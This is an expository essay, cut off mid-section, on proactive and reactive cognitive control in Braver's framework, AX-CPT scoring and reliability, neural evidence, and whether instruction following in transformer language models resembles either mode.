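# Proactive and reactive cognitive control, and which of them instruction following in language models resembles

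## Keeping a goal in mind or recalling it when needed

Cognitive control is the regulation of thought and action to fit a current goal, especially against habit or distraction. For example, suppose a woman decides at four in the afternoon to buy milk on the way home from work, and keeps the errand in mind. She turns down a meeting at half past five because the shop shuts at six. She drives home a little more slowly than usual, watching for the turning, and stops at the shop. Now suppose she makes the same decision at breakfast and then stops thinking about it. She agrees to the late meeting, drives home at her normal speed with her mind on other things, and remembers the milk only when she sees the shop's sign, by which time the shop may have shut.

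The psychologist Todd Braver built the dual-mechanisms framework on this difference. *The variable nature of cognitive control* (Braver, 2012) defines cognitive control as the ability to regulate, coordinate and sequence thoughts and actions in line with internally maintained goals, and proposes that it works in two modes. Proactive control keeps a goal active in advance, so that it is already shaping attention, perception and action when a demanding event arrives. Reactive control brings the goal back only when an event requires it. Braver calls the first mode "early selection" and the second "late correction", and illustrates them with a grocery errand much like the one above.

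In both versions of the story, the woman has the goal stored in memory all day, since otherwise the sign could not have reminded her of it. The versions differ in whether the goal is *active*, meaning that it is influencing what she does at the moment. Braver says the framework makes no claim about whether people encode their goals verbally or have conscious access to them, so a goal can be "in mind" in this sense without being in words or in awareness.

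The shop sign works as a trigger because she associates it with the errand. Braver describes another kind of trigger, conflict, and illustrates it with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. When the word "blue" appears in red ink, the habit of reading favours the wrong answer. People who keep the goal "name the ink" active between words are less affected by this habit. Those who let the goal lapse can still answer correctly, because the conflict reminds them of it, but they answer later. When the word and ink agree, there is no conflict, so they may never recall the goal on that trial, and an observer wouldn't notice because reading the word also gives the right answer.

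| | Proactive control | Reactive control |
|---|---|---|
| When the goal is active | Continuously, from before the event until the goal is complete | Briefly, when the intention forms and again once something triggers it |
| What activates it | An advance cue that is strong and reliable enough to prepare on | The event itself, through conflict or through an association with the goal |
| What it costs | Mental capacity for the whole interval, and some openness to the unexpected | Little during the interval, then a fresh retrieval each time, often with a slower response |
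| What makes it fail | Missing or misleading advance cues; a delay too long to sustain | A faint or ambiguous trigger; distraction at the moment the trigger appears |

"Proactive" also has two meanings unrelated to proactive control. Software engineers call a system that takes the initiative a "proactive agent", and memory researchers use "proactive interference" to mean that old material disrupts memory for new material.

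### What each mode costs, and how it fails

Keeping a goal in mind can slow down whatever else a person is doing. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments on prospective memory, which is memory for things one means to do later. In one, participants judged whether strings of letters were real words, and also had to press a special key if any of six target words appeared. The extra intention slowed their word judgements substantially, and the people who slowed down most were the best at remembering to press the key.

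Both main theories accept that people respond more slowly while watching for targets, but they explain the slowing differently. The usual explanation is that watching for the targets uses up limited capacity. Delay theorists think people deliberately hold back their responses so that evidence about a possible target has time to build up, according to *A Brief Introduction*, a page from the prospective-memory laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. The laboratory reports behavioural results that favour the capacity explanation, but it is not neutral, because its researchers helped to develop that explanation.

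Braver adds that sustained commitment to one goal makes a person's thinking more "brittle", or less sensitive to unexpected but relevant information. For example, a driver intent on buying milk at one particular shop may go straight past another with milk in the window.

Reactive control avoids most of this. Between forming the intention and meeting the trigger, the woman's capacity is free for her job, but she depends on the trigger to bring the intention back. Some prospective-memory experiments test this dependence in people who have stopped holding the intention in mind. In one that McDaniel and colleagues describe, the target appeared only once, after more than 500 trials of the word-judging task, when few participants were still watching for it. Participants mostly remembered if the target was something the task already led them to process, such as a particular word. If the task gave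 them no reason to notice the target, such as a string's first letter, they mostly failed unless they happened to be watching for it around that time. A trigger therefore has to fall where attention already is, in a form that matches the way the person stored the goal.

Another experiment from the same review shows how strong a well-matched cue can be. The researchers gave people an intention, told them it was suspended until a later phase, and occasionally stopped them to ask what they were thinking about. None of the 82 participants reported thinking about the intention before the first target appeared, but about 40 per cent did just after it. This is good evidence that a cue can bring back a goal that people were not keeping in mind. It also suggests that a cue only works some of the time, though the figure would probably be higher among people who needed to act on the intention, which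 these participants did not.

Recalling a goal when needed also takes some mental capacity. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* cites experiments in which generating random numbers, a very demanding second task, disrupted this sort of spontaneous remembering, while a moderately demanding task did not.

The late meeting is a different kind of failure, and no experiment built around a single key press would reveal it. The trigger worked, but the goal of running the errand was inactive until half past six, so it could not influence the choice made at three, when the day's schedule could still be changed. Braver counts this among the disadvantages of the reactive strategy.

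Braver argues that people have two modes of control because each has drawbacks, and a mind with only one would do badly in many ordinary situations. He thinks everyone can use both, perhaps even at the same time, but tends to favour one or the other depending on the situation and the person. The length of the delay is one influence. Keeping the milk in mind from four o'clock is feasible, but keeping it in mind from breakfast would crowd out the day's work.

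Some of the evidence for a shifting balance comes from Braver's laboratory, where 80 people each performed four tasks under three conditions. One task was the AX-CPT, in which the right response to a letter depends on an earlier letter. In one condition, participants knew in advance that they would need control. In another, they found out only after a trial began, from features of the trial itself. Washington University in St. Louis' *Who's in cognitive control?* (2021) quotes Braver comparing this to a driver who has no plan to stop until a stop sign appears, and then slows at once. Brain activity differed between the conditions in broadly the same way for most participants, but the size of the difference varied from person to person.

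The two modes are harder to separate than the stop sign example suggests. Braver, Kizhner and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control Project* that a person who prepares less will run into more conflict and so need more late correction, so a change in one mode tends to change the other. In 2012 Braver listed the independence of the two mechanisms as unconfirmed. He also wanted formal models that explain how the balance shifts without assuming an overseer in the head that somehow knows which mode is needed.

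### What a language model works with

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Tokens for Anthropic's model Claude average about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write a reply, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of several hundred words takes at least several hundred rounds.

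The model's context is the text it works from in a given round. In a conversation, this includes both sides of the conversation so far and any documents or search results the software has inserted. The context has a maximum size, which is a million tokens for some of Anthropic's models.

A language model's context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Jurafsky and Martin quote from a 1,700-word system prompt written for Claude Opus 4. One of its instructions is that any bullet points the model uses should each be at least a sentence or two long, unless the user asks for something else. As with the errand, the instruction comes first, and the occasion for it may come thousands of tokens later, after much unrelated material, or never.

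Putting an instruction in the context does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin stress that only the context and the network's temporary activity change. Training may have made the model good at following instructions in general, but this particular instruction has to affect the output through the context, anew in each conversation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use information from their context through a mechanism called attention. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. The vector that the model computes at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. At each layer, attention updates a token's hidden state with a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. The chapter on transformers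 by Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrates this with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To represent "it", the model gives the most weight to "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either.

The weights come from a comparison. From each token's hidden state the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token *i* and the key of an earlier token *j* together yield a score, their dot product divided by the square root of their length:

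score(*i*, *j*) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights α that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

outputᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

A layer performs this operation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. The formula does not require token *j* to be close to token *i*, so a word near the end of a long conversation can take information directly from the system prompt at the beginning if the keys there match its query well enough to receive some weight.

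### The question

A language model does nothing between one token and the next. The round ends, the program appends the token to the text, and a new round begins. *State over Tokens* (2025) concludes from this that the text is the only thing that carries information from round to round. In practice, models also store vectors for the earlier tokens in the key-value cache, but this only saves computation, because the model could recompute the same vectors from the text. If the paper is right, nothing in the model corresponds to the woman who keeps the milk in mind from four o'clock until six. The instruction stays in the text, and the model has a mechanism for consulting it. Because a model keeps no running thought apart from what it has stored, it may seem able only to retrieve a goal when needed, which Braver calls reactive control.

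That inference is premature. Reactive control starts only when something triggers it, whereas attention operates at every token, whether or not anything has called for the instruction. Nor can we infer what a model's stored vectors contain from the fact that it could rebuild them. The model computed them with the system prompt already in context, so they may contain more than the words of the conversation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the cache of these vectors as an internal state in the engineering sense, a summary of the past that is enough, together with the next input, to determine what the system does next.

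But a stored summary of the past is not yet an active goal, since the woman who forgot about the milk at breakfast had her goal stored too. It remains to be settled whether an instruction in a model's context shapes the processing of each token before the occasion for it arises, as in proactive control, or has its effect only when the occasion comes, as in reactive control. The distinction may also not apply cleanly to a machine that works in separate rounds, because it was drawn for creatures with limited capacity and a continuous stream of activity.

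Whether models keep an instruction in mind or recall it when needed affects how developers should address instruction drift, which is declining adherence to an instruction that is still in the context and that nobody has withdrawn. For example, a chatbot whose system prompt says to answer only in French might begin slipping into English after fifty exchanges. If following an instruction is like recalling a goal, the fault lies at the moment of the slip. Perhaps nothing in the latest message was enough to bring the instruction back, and a clearer reminder at that point would help. If it is more like keeping a goal in mind, the fault lies in the previous fifty exchanges, because of how long the instruction had to last and what competed with it. Anthropic's *Context windows* advises developers that choosing what goes into the context matters as much as how much room there is. That advice is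 sensible on either account, so it doesn't help a developer decide which fault to address.

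## The AX-CPT and what its errors reveal

Researchers can't directly observe whether a person is keeping a goal active, and in most situations both modes of control lead to the right action. To tell the modes apart, they need a task in which the two lead to different mistakes. Most studies of the two modes have used the AX-CPT, the AX version of the Continuous Performance Test, according to *Inducing Proactive Control Shifts in the AX-CPT* (Gonthier, Macnamara and colleagues, 2016). Researchers have since adapted the test for language models.

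### Four kinds of trial

In the AX-CPT, a letter called the cue appears on a screen and then disappears. A few seconds later, a second letter, called the probe, appears. The participant presses a "target" button if the cue was A and the probe is X, and a different button for any other pair. Researchers write B for any cue other than A and Y for any probe other than X, so there are four kinds of trial: AX, AY, BX and BY.

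In the classic version, 70 per cent of trials are AX and the other three kinds make up 10 per cent each. Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, note that later versions change these proportions but always keep AX far more common than AY or BX. Research on age differences, such as *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging*, still uses the classic split.

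Participants develop two habits because some trial types are much more common than others. Out of 100 trials, 80 begin with A, and 70 of those 80 (87.5 per cent) continue with X, so participants come to expect X after A. Likewise, 70 of the 80 trials that end in X began with A, so participants get used to pressing the target button when they see X, which is usually right.

Suppose a participant prepares as soon as she sees the cue. After an A, she gets ready to press the target button. She then responds quickly if an X follows, but if a Y follows, she has prepared the wrong response and must stop herself or make an error. After a B, she gets ready to press the other button, which is correct whatever comes next, so she is unlikely to mistake an X for a target.

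Now suppose she lets the cue go and thinks back to it only when the probe appears. A Y is easy because it never requires the target button, so she can answer without remembering the cue. An X is harder because she has to recall the cue when she is already inclined by habit to press the target button, so on BX trials she answers late or wrongly.

| Trial | Share in the classic task | Correct button | If she prepares at the cue | If she thinks back at the probe |
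|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 70% | Target | Fast and accurate | Usually right, because habit agrees with the rule |
| AY | 10% | Non-target | Slow or wrong | Easy |
| BX | 10% | Non-target | Easy | Slow or wrong |
| BY | 10% | Non-target | Easy | Easy |

BY trials serve as a control. Neither letter suggests the target button, so mistakes there point to general carelessness or confusion.

### Turning errors into scores

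The proactive behavioural index compares the two difficult kinds of trial:

index = (AY − BX) / (AY + BX)

In the index, AY and BX can stand for error rates or average response times. Suppose two participants each see 100 AY trials and 100 BX trials. One makes errors on 12 per cent of AY trials and 6 per cent of BX trials, so her index is (12 − 6) / (12 + 6) = +0.33, on the proactive side. The other makes errors on 6 per cent of AY trials and 12 per cent of BX trials, so her index is −0.33, on the reactive side. Both make 18 errors, but their scores differ because the index measures only how errors are split between the two trial types.

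Zeros cause trouble. Someone with no BX errors scores +1 whether she made one AY error or five, and someone with no errors of either kind has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero. Gonthier and colleagues use the customary correction, which adds half an error and one trial before computing each error rate:

corrected error rate = (errors + 0.5) / (trials + 1)

With ten AY trials and ten BX trials, a participant who makes no BX errors now scores +0.50 with one AY error and +0.83 with five. But a single BX error would lower the +0.50 score to zero.

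Another score, context sensitivity, measures how well a participant distinguishes an X that follows A from an X that follows something else:

d′ = z(AX hits) − z(BX false alarms)

A hit is a correct target press on an AX trial, and a false alarm is a mistaken target press on a BX trial. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A participant with 95 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms has d′ = 1.645 − (−1.282), or about 2.93. If her false alarms rose to 20 per cent, d′ would fall to about 2.49. The formula does not include AY trials, so d′ does not measure how much preparing for an X harms performance when the X never comes.

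The A-cue bias fills that gap. It is half the sum of z(AX hits) and z(AY false alarms). It rises with a participant's readiness to press the target button after an A, whatever the probe. If both invented participants had 95 per cent AX hits, the one with 12 per cent AY errors would have a bias of 0.23 and the one with 6 per cent would have a bias of 0.05.

### Moving people from one mode to the other

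If these scores are valid, they should change when experimenters alter how people do the task. Gonthier and colleagues tested this in three experiments on healthy young adults. They changed the mix of trials to 40 per cent AX, 10 per cent AY, 10 per cent BX and 40 per cent BY, so that A and B cues were equally common and X followed A 80 per cent of the time.

The first experiment, with 76 students in the final sample, tried to make people more proactive. Each student did the standard task in one session. In a second session, 4 to 14 days later, the experimenters told the students that an X was very likely after an A, asked them to prepare their response during the gap, and gave them 60 practice trials. AY errors rose by half, as the theory predicts. BX errors did not fall, but the students answered BX trials 36 milliseconds faster, compared with 17 milliseconds faster on AY trials. BX errors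 probably had little room to fall, since about half the students had made none in the first session.

The second experiment aimed for the opposite effect. Ninety-two students did the standard task and a version with 24 extra trials in which the probe was a digit and they had to press nothing. These "no-go" trials were equally likely after an A or a B, so the cue became a poorer guide to what to do. In this version, BX errors more than tripled, while AY errors fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Responses were also slower, by 137 milliseconds on BX trials and 79 on AY trials.

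The third experiment combined the two methods. Thirty-three students did the no-go version, then returned a week later for strategy training, in which they had to say aloud during the gap which button they were preparing to press. Training reduced BX errors, which now started well above zero and so had room to fall.

| Experiment and condition | AY errors | BX errors | Average index (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
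| 1: standard task | 13.6% | 4.5% | +0.38 |
| 1: after strategy training | 20.8% | 4.4% | +0.50 |
| 2: standard task | 10.0% | 5.8% | +0.11 |
| 2: with no-go trials | 7.8% | 20.1% | −0.28 |
| 3: with no-go trials | 8.1% | 20.3% | −0.29 |
| 3: no-go trials after strategy training | 27.8% | 13.3% | +0.22 |

The index column averages the corrected scores of individual students, so it doesn't follow exactly from the error rates beside it.

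Practice could confound the first and third experiments, because training always came second. Gonthier and colleagues checked the first experiment for this and found no drift towards proactive control across the blocks before training. The second experiment avoids the problem because half the students did the no-go version first.

These shifts are large and mostly in the directions the framework predicts. They establish that people who prepare make more AY errors, but it is less clear what those people were keeping in mind. In the third experiment, training also raised mistaken presses on no-go trials, from 10 to 25 per cent after an A and from 18 to 37 per cent after a B, which suggests that the students had a finger ready to move. A student who chose a button at the cue and then forgot the letter would make the same errors as one who kept the letter and the rule in mind throughout, so we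 can't tell from errors alone whether students had prepared a movement or were maintaining a goal.

### Other sources of AY and BX errors

Surprise may add to the difficulty of AY trials. In the classic task, Y follows A only one time in eight, whereas X follows B half the time. Any difficulty with unexpected letters will therefore affect AY trials more than BX trials and raise the index. The 40/10/10/40 split reduces this problem because it makes Y after A and X after B equally rare.

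Stopping a prepared response is a separate skill from preparing it, and people may differ in it. Two participants could prepare equally often, yet the one who is better at cancelling a wrong movement would make fewer AY errors and look less proactive. Lieder and Iwama (2021), in *Toward a formal theory of proactivity*, cite pupil measurements and unusually slow AY responses as signs that people do sometimes cancel. To test the idea, they fitted mathematical models of the task, with and without a cancelling step, to data from each of the 92 students in the second experiment by Gonthier and colleagues. For every student, their main model, which has no cancelling step, outperformed both models that had one.

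That result counts against cancelling as a major source of errors, but it doesn't rule it out. The comparison penalised models for extra complexity, and each student had only ten AY trials in each condition. The models also predict which button a person presses, whereas much of the evidence for cancelling comes from response times. Only someone who has prepared a response needs to cancel it, so slow responses on AY trials would still be a sign of preparation, though not a pure measure of how much.

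BX errors are harder to interpret, because they may show no control at all. The model built by Lieder and Iwama makes this explicit for the classic 70/10/10/10 task:

- A participant who acts on an intention formed at the cue is right on one AY trial in eight and on every BX trial. (She is sometimes right on AY trials because the model assumes that she occasionally expects a Y.)
- A participant who acts on habit alone, pressing whichever button usually goes with the probe, is right on every AY trial and on one BX trial in eight.
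- A participant who recalls the cue and the rule at the probe is right on every trial.

On this account, successful reactive control produces no errors of either kind. BX errors come from people who neither prepared nor thought back, or who tried to think back and failed. A negative index based on errors therefore shows that a person didn't rely on the cue in advance, but not that she used reactive control well, or at all. Response times are more informative, since someone who thinks back successfully should be accurate but slow on BX trials.

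The index also assumes that a person prepares to a similar degree after either cue. But a B cue settles the answer while an A cue leaves some doubt, so it makes sense to prepare more often after a B. When Lieder and Iwama fitted their model to an earlier experiment, they estimated that unrewarded participants prepared on about 20 per cent of A-cue trials and 80 per cent of B-cue trials. Someone who prepared only after a B would do well on both AY and BX trials, so her index would be close to zero, like that of a person who did badly on both.

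### One scale or two mechanisms

This bears on a dispute over whether the two modes are opposite ends of one scale or separate mechanisms. Many studies treat them as one scale, on which becoming less proactive means becoming more reactive. If they are separate, a person can use both, either or neither, and Gonthier and colleagues acknowledge that the proactive behavioural index would then conflate them. They proposed testing this by finding a way to strengthen reactive control alone, which should reduce BX errors and slow BX responses without adding AY errors.

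Tang, Bugg and colleagues (2023), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control (DMCC) project*, tried this online with the same four tasks that Braver's laboratory had used in the scanner. The AX-CPT results come from 121 adults aged 22 to 64. Each did a baseline version with no-go trials, a proactive version with strategy training, and a reactive version. In the reactive version, a border appeared a quarter of a second before the probe, red on AY, BX and no-go trials and white on the easy ones. The experimenters did not explain the colours. Participants could not tell from a red border which button to press, but they could learn that it marked a difficult trial. It appeared too late to help them prepare during the gap between cue and probe.

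| | Baseline | Proactive version | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors on BX compared with BY trials (percentage points) | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Extra response time on BX compared with BY trials (milliseconds) | 91 | 56 | 130 |
| Context sensitivity (d′) | 2.61 | 3.12 | 2.84 |

Both versions reduced BX errors, but strategy training made BX responses faster and the red border made them slower. That is hard to explain with a single scale, because BX errors should have gone up if the border had simply made people less proactive. The A-cue bias fits this reading, since it rose from 0.03 to 0.42 with strategy training and was far lower in the reactive version. Participants did the baseline first, then the reactive version and then the proactive one, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it could not easily make BX responses slower in the second version and faster in the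 third.

The older scores do not describe these results well. Context sensitivity (d′) improved in both versions, so a higher d′ does not indicate which mode improved. The proactive behavioural index for errors was +0.18 in the proactive version and −0.19 in the reactive one, but the negative score does not show that people made fewer BX errors than at baseline. Tang and colleagues now prefer the A-cue bias as a measure of proactive control and extra BX response time as a measure of reactive control, though they still report the index for comparison with earlier work.

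The Stroop task is another way to test whether proactive and reactive control are independent. Experimenters can make conflict common throughout a list, which should encourage people to keep "name the ink" active from word to word. Or they can make it common only for words in certain ink colours, so that the colour triggers control. Tang and colleagues did both, and included neutral colours for which half the words conflicted in every version. Frequent conflict throughout the list reduced the slowing on neutral colours from 118 to 93 milliseconds. Frequent conflict in particular colours reduced the slowing for those colours from 152 to 94 milliseconds, but not for the neutral ones, where it was 127. Control triggered by particular colours apparently does not extend to other colours.

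The design came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, in which 89 people named pictures of animals with animal names printed over them. The benefit people got from list-wide conflict correlated weakly and negatively (−0.26) with the benefit they got from conflict tied to particular pictures, whereas a single mechanism should have produced a positive correlation. List-wide conflict also slowed people down when the word and picture agreed, which makes sense if they had stopped relying on the word. Tang and colleagues predicted the same slowing but did not find it, so only part of the evidence for separate mechanisms has held up.

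Lieder and Iwama addressed the question by comparing models. In one, a person who prepares at the cue can still think back at the probe. In a rival, anyone who has prepared acts on the intention. The first model fitted better for 74 per cent of the 92 students, but the evidence was weak for most of them and clearer for only 11 per cent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that proactive and reactive control are independent, and the red-border experiment is stronger evidence.

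People who prepare less have more left to correct, so a single scale can still describe the results of many experiments well enough, even if it is wrong about what causes them.

### How far to trust one person's score

The results so far are averages over groups, and a score that works well for groups can still be a poor measure of an individual. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. One common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, is high when a person's results on different trials agree, and researchers usually want it to be at least 0.70.

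That figure is hard to reach with the AX-CPT because the trials that matter most are the rarest, and healthy young adults make few errors on them. Cooper and colleagues analysed accuracy in several sets of data, including the second experiment by Gonthier and colleagues. In that experiment's standard condition, alpha was 0.39 for AY trials and 0.31 for BX trials. In the no-go condition, which had shifted the group so strongly, it was 0.15 for AY trials and 0.39 for BX trials. Low reliability also limits the correlations researchers can find. A measure with a reliability of 0.31 could be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.56 with another trait, even if researchers measured that trait perfectly and the two traits were identical.

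Reliability also depends on who takes the test. Cooper and colleagues compared this experiment with a very similar one at Temple University, where students made more BX errors and differed more from one another, and alpha for BX trials was 0.77. AY scores over three sessions were also more reliable in people with schizophrenia (0.89) than in healthy volunteers (0.65), whose scores vary less. A correlation may therefore be weaker in one group than in another because the task measures that group less reliably, not because their minds work differently.

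In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023) reply that the poor reliability is partly due to the usual statistics. Alpha assumes that everyone sees the same items in the same order, but the AX-CPT shuffles its trials, and people change their approach as they practise. Averaging a person's trials into one number also discards the variation between trials. They gave the four-task battery twice to 128 people, over 30 online sessions. Traditional statistics, including ones that avoid alpha's assumptions, again suggested poor reliability. They then used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's average and variability together with those of the group, and moves uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. With this model, test-retest reliability was good to excellent in almost every task and condition.

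This restores support for the claim that people differ in stable ways on a task, but it is less help to a researcher with ten BX trials per person and a hand-computed index. For the AX-CPT, Snijder and colleagues modelled the extra response time on BX trials rather than errors or the proactive behavioural index, and their participants completed far more trials than most experiments include.

The better estimates also exposed a problem for the framework. Braver's account treats the two modes as general tendencies, so people who are more proactive on the AX-CPT should tend to be more proactive on the Stroop task too. But correlations between tasks stayed low regardless of which version of the tasks people did or which statistics Snijder and colleagues used. Unreliable measurement could have explained this before, but it is a weak explanation now that the estimates are reliable.

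Defenders of the framework can point to the group results, which confirmed 20 of the 26 main predictions for the battery, including some in every task. These results are compatible with low correlations between people's scores on different tasks. Strategy training can make nearly everyone more proactive on the AX-CPT, and frequent conflict can do the same on the Stroop task, without the same people being the most proactive on both. The evidence is therefore better for two ways of doing a task than for two types of person, and someone's AX-CPT score is a poor guide to how they will handle a different task.

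## How the brain maintains a goal and how it brings one back

Brain activity during the gap between the cue and the probe is more direct evidence than errors on the AX-CPT, which can't show whether a person kept the cue in mind or had only prepared a button press. Braver expects proactive control to involve activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer part of the front of the brain, that lasts through the gap. With reactive control, this activity should rise only briefly, after the probe appears, and a wider set of regions should also become active.

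### From the cue to the response

Take a BX trial, on which habit favours the wrong button. On Braver's account, proactive control leads a participant to the right answer in these steps:

1. She sees the B.
2. Neurons in the midbrain release a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger, which lets information about the B into the lateral prefrontal cortex.
3. Neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex stay active after the letter has gone, which preserves the information.
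4. Their activity favours the non-target button before the X appears, so the habit has less effect when it does.

The dopamine burst opens a gate to the memory that holds goals. This memory needs a gate because it has to keep the current goal through distractions but replace it when a new goal arrives. *On the control of control* (Braver and Cohen, 2000) describes a neural network model in which dopamine bursts open the gate and also train the system to recognise which information is worth letting in. Without this training, the model would need something else to decide which cues matter, such as the overseer in the head that Braver wants to avoid. The simulation showed that such a mechanism can work, but not that the brain uses it. More recently, Braver and colleagues have proposed that dopamine bursts update the goal and a steady background level of dopamine helps to maintain it.

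Causal evidence shows that the prefrontal cortex matters when the cue arrives. In *Role of prefrontal cortex and the midbrain dopamine system in working memory updating*, D'Ardenne, Eshel and colleagues (2012) applied single magnetic pulses to people's right lateral prefrontal cortex during a memory task. Pulses just after the cue, well before any response, impaired responses that depended on the cue more than responses that did not. The evidence about dopamine is weaker. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, showed brief midbrain responses after the cues, as a gate would require. These responses correlated with performance and with activity in the same prefrontal region. But fMRI does not detect dopamine, and a correlation does not show that the midbrain opened a gate.

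A later experiment raises doubts about some modellers' view that the striatum, a structure deep in the brain with many dopamine receptors, opens the gate. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reports a test of this view with an unusually powerful scanner. Participants saw a series of Xs and Os in coloured frames, and said whether each letter matched the last one in a red frame. They then had to remember the new letter if its frame was red, or keep the old one in mind if it was blue. A red frame after a blue one should therefore open the gate, and participants were slower on these trials than when one red frame followed another (916 milliseconds against 856). Yet the researchers found no evidence that opening the gate activated the striatum, although an earlier study with a weaker scanner had. The striatum and the dopamine-producing midbrain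 did become active when participants replaced one letter with a different one. Dopamine may therefore have more to do with changing the contents of memory than with opening a gate beforehand, though the journal's reviewers cautioned that firm conclusions about dopamine require more direct measurements of it.

### From the conflict back to the goal

In reactive control, the goal is inactive when the event occurs, so the brain has to detect that it needs the goal. One proposal is that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, does this. According to *Conflict and Cognitive Control in the Brain*, this region monitors the amount of conflict in processing, while the lateral prefrontal cortex maintains the task's requirements and favours the appropriate response.

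Detecting conflict doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model that Botvinick and colleagues published in 2001 calculates conflict by multiplying the activations of two incompatible responses, so it is high only when both are active at the same time. Suppose someone doing the Stroop task sees the word "red" in red ink. If the response "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "blue" has 0.1, the conflict is 0.09. If the word is "blue" in red ink, reading activates "blue" while the ink activates "red", and activations of 0.6 and 0.5 would give 0.30. The rise prompts the lateral prefrontal cortex to reactivate the goal "name the ink", which strengthens the response to the colour in time to correct the answer.

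However, conflict shows only that something is wrong, not what the person was supposed to be doing. The goal itself has to come from elsewhere, partly from long-term memory. Braver suggests that associations can reactivate a goal through the medial temporal lobe, a region that helps people remember particular events, or through areas towards the back of the brain. These associations can also bring back a goal without any conflict, as the shop sign did.

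De Pisapia and Braver (2006), in *A model of dual control mechanisms through anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex interactions*, combined proactive and reactive control in one computational model of the Stroop task. Short-term conflict, such as that from one difficult word, briefly activates one part of the model's prefrontal cortex, which suppresses the irrelevant word just before it can interfere. A separate unit tracks conflict over a much longer period, so a run of difficult words produces sustained activity in a different prefrontal module, which prepares the model to process ink colour before the next word appears. The recent history of conflict determines which mode the model uses, so it needs no separate mechanism to choose between them.

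The model closely fitted response times, accuracy and brain activity from an earlier experiment with people, but that experiment used only one task. Braver later described such models as limited to particular tasks and effects. The model also puts sustained and brief activity in separate modules, whereas in Braver's 2012 account many prefrontal regions can show either pattern, depending on the task.

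### Sustained and brief activity in brain recordings

The two patterns are difficult to separate with fMRI because its signal is slow. A region that is more active during a difficult block of trials than an easy one may have been active throughout the block, or it may have responded more strongly to each trial. In *Neural Mechanisms of Transient and Sustained Cognitive Control during Task Switching*, Braver, Reynolds and Donaldson (2003) varied the time between trials so that they could estimate a region's steady activity separately from its response to each trial.

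Thirteen people classified words. A cue before each word told them to judge either whether the object was man-made or natural, or whether it was larger or smaller than a computer monitor. In some blocks the judgement was always the same, and in others it varied at random. People took 969 milliseconds on average in the single-task blocks. In the mixed blocks, they took 1,053 milliseconds when the judgement repeated and 1,129 when it changed. Mixing the tasks therefore slowed people even when the judgement repeated, as one would expect if they were keeping both tasks ready.

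Two areas at the very front of the right prefrontal cortex, and one in the anterior cingulate, were more active throughout the mixed blocks, but their activity did not differ between repeats and changes. Areas in the left lateral prefrontal cortex and left parietal cortex responded to individual trials, without a higher steady level in the mixed blocks. This is good evidence that sustained and brief activity can each occur without the other. But the separation between regions may be less clean than it looks, because Braver and colleagues selected only regions that passed every test for one pattern and failed every test for the other, which excluded any region that showed both.

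The left lateral areas were also more active during the cue and preparation period on the trials with the fastest responses. On the slowest trials, they were more active later, when the word appeared and people chose a response. The same areas may therefore contribute to preparation on one trial and to late correction on another, which fits Braver's 2012 account better than the idea that separate modules handle the two.

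Expectations can cause a similar change. Braver describes an experiment he ran with Burgess in which people judged whether an item belonged to a set they were remembering. Some items were misleading because they had appeared recently but did not belong to the current set. When misleading items were rare, a part of the left prefrontal cortex became more active after they appeared. When they were common, neighbouring areas became more active on all trials during the delay before the item appeared, when participants could not yet know whether it would be misleading.

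Electrodes inside the brain show the timing of activity much more precisely. In *Neural dynamics of proactive and reactive cognitive control in medial and lateral prefrontal cortex*, Khan, Hoy and colleagues (2025) recorded from 23 epilepsy patients during a Stroop task. Conflicting words made up a sixth, a third or half of the trials in a block, and a neutral string, "XXXX", always made up a third. When conflict was common, it slowed people less and produced weaker responses in both the medial (inner) and lateral prefrontal cortex, as expected if people were preparing for it.

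Khan and colleagues also found a sign of preparation in blocks with frequent conflict. A slow rhythm called theta grew stronger in the medial prefrontal cortex about half a second before the stimulus appeared. They looked only at trials that followed a neutral string, so the rhythm was not a reaction to conflict on the previous trial. But they report it for the medial region, which researchers usually associate with detecting conflict, and not for the lateral region, where Braver's framework places the goal. The rhythm may reflect readiness for a difficult trial without representing the instruction to name the ink.

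### Why a rational agent would mix the modes

Even if the brain can both maintain a goal and bring one back, it isn't obvious that it should do both. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the contextual diffusion decision model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until she is confident enough to respond. The model tracks one quantity for evidence about the cue and another for evidence about the probe. Each is positive if the evidence favours one letter, negative if it favours the other, and zero if there is no evidence.

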